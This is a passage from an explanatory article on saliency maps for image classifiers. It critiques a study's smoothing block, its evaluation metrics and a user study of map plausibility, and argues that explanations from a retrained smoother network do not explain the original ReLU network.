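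The smoothing block improved ROS on all three datasets, but by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and the result never matched that of ordinary training. The researchers also tried mean and median filters in place of the Gaussian. According to their formula, the Gaussian's standard deviation is at least 4.5 cells on a 3 by 3 grid, so its nine weights are almost equal and it is practically a mean filter.

The two filters should therefore give nearly the same results, but on Imagenette the ROS was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the mean filter. That difference is more than twice the improvement from adding the Gaussian block, which suggests that differences between training runs account for much of the variation in the table. The paper reports no repeated runs to check this. It also doesn't test the smoothing block with ordinary training, so the effect of the block alone is unknown.

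The ROAD scores were about the same or better with smoothing. But the maps came from different networks, and a network that loses accuracy quickly when pixels are missing can score higher without a better map.

### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues showed raw gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and rated two statements on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced the maps.

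| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Based on the map, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58 per cent found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27 per cent chose the adversarial network's and 15 per cent the ordinary network's. They often described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial maps as sharp but incomplete.

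These ratings measure how plausible the maps are. The students had no way to tell whether a map was faithful, and they put the least trust in the classifier that was most accurate on ordinary images. Their distrust of it may be justified where someone might tamper with the images, because it fails almost completely under attack. But the maps did not show them that difference either.

### A smoother network is a different network

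Suppose a ReLU network has learned f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), and a smoother network trained on the same data has learned g(x) = x. The raw slope of g is 1 everywhere. It has a gap of zero as an explanation of g, but a mean squared gap of 2 as an explanation of f, which is more than the 1.5 for SmoothGrad applied to f with σ = 0.1. The zero gap therefore gives no information about the ReLU network that g replaced.

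This objection is much weaker if the smoother network is the one deployed. Ordinary accuracy tests can then show whether the network still does its job. If g classifies as well as f, the task did not need the ripple. If g does worse, the loss in accuracy roughly measures how much the ripple helped, provided that both networks were equally well trained.

A smoother network's map may still help explain the original network. It did in Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-removal test, perhaps because both networks relied on many of the same parts of the image. But the standard network in that test also used softplus, so the result doesn't directly apply to ReLU networks.

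Retraining often isn't an option for a ReLU network that is already in use. A hospital that wants to know why its network misclassified a particular scan needs an explanation of that network. A newly trained softplus network might classify the scan correctly, and its saliency map would then not explain the mistake.
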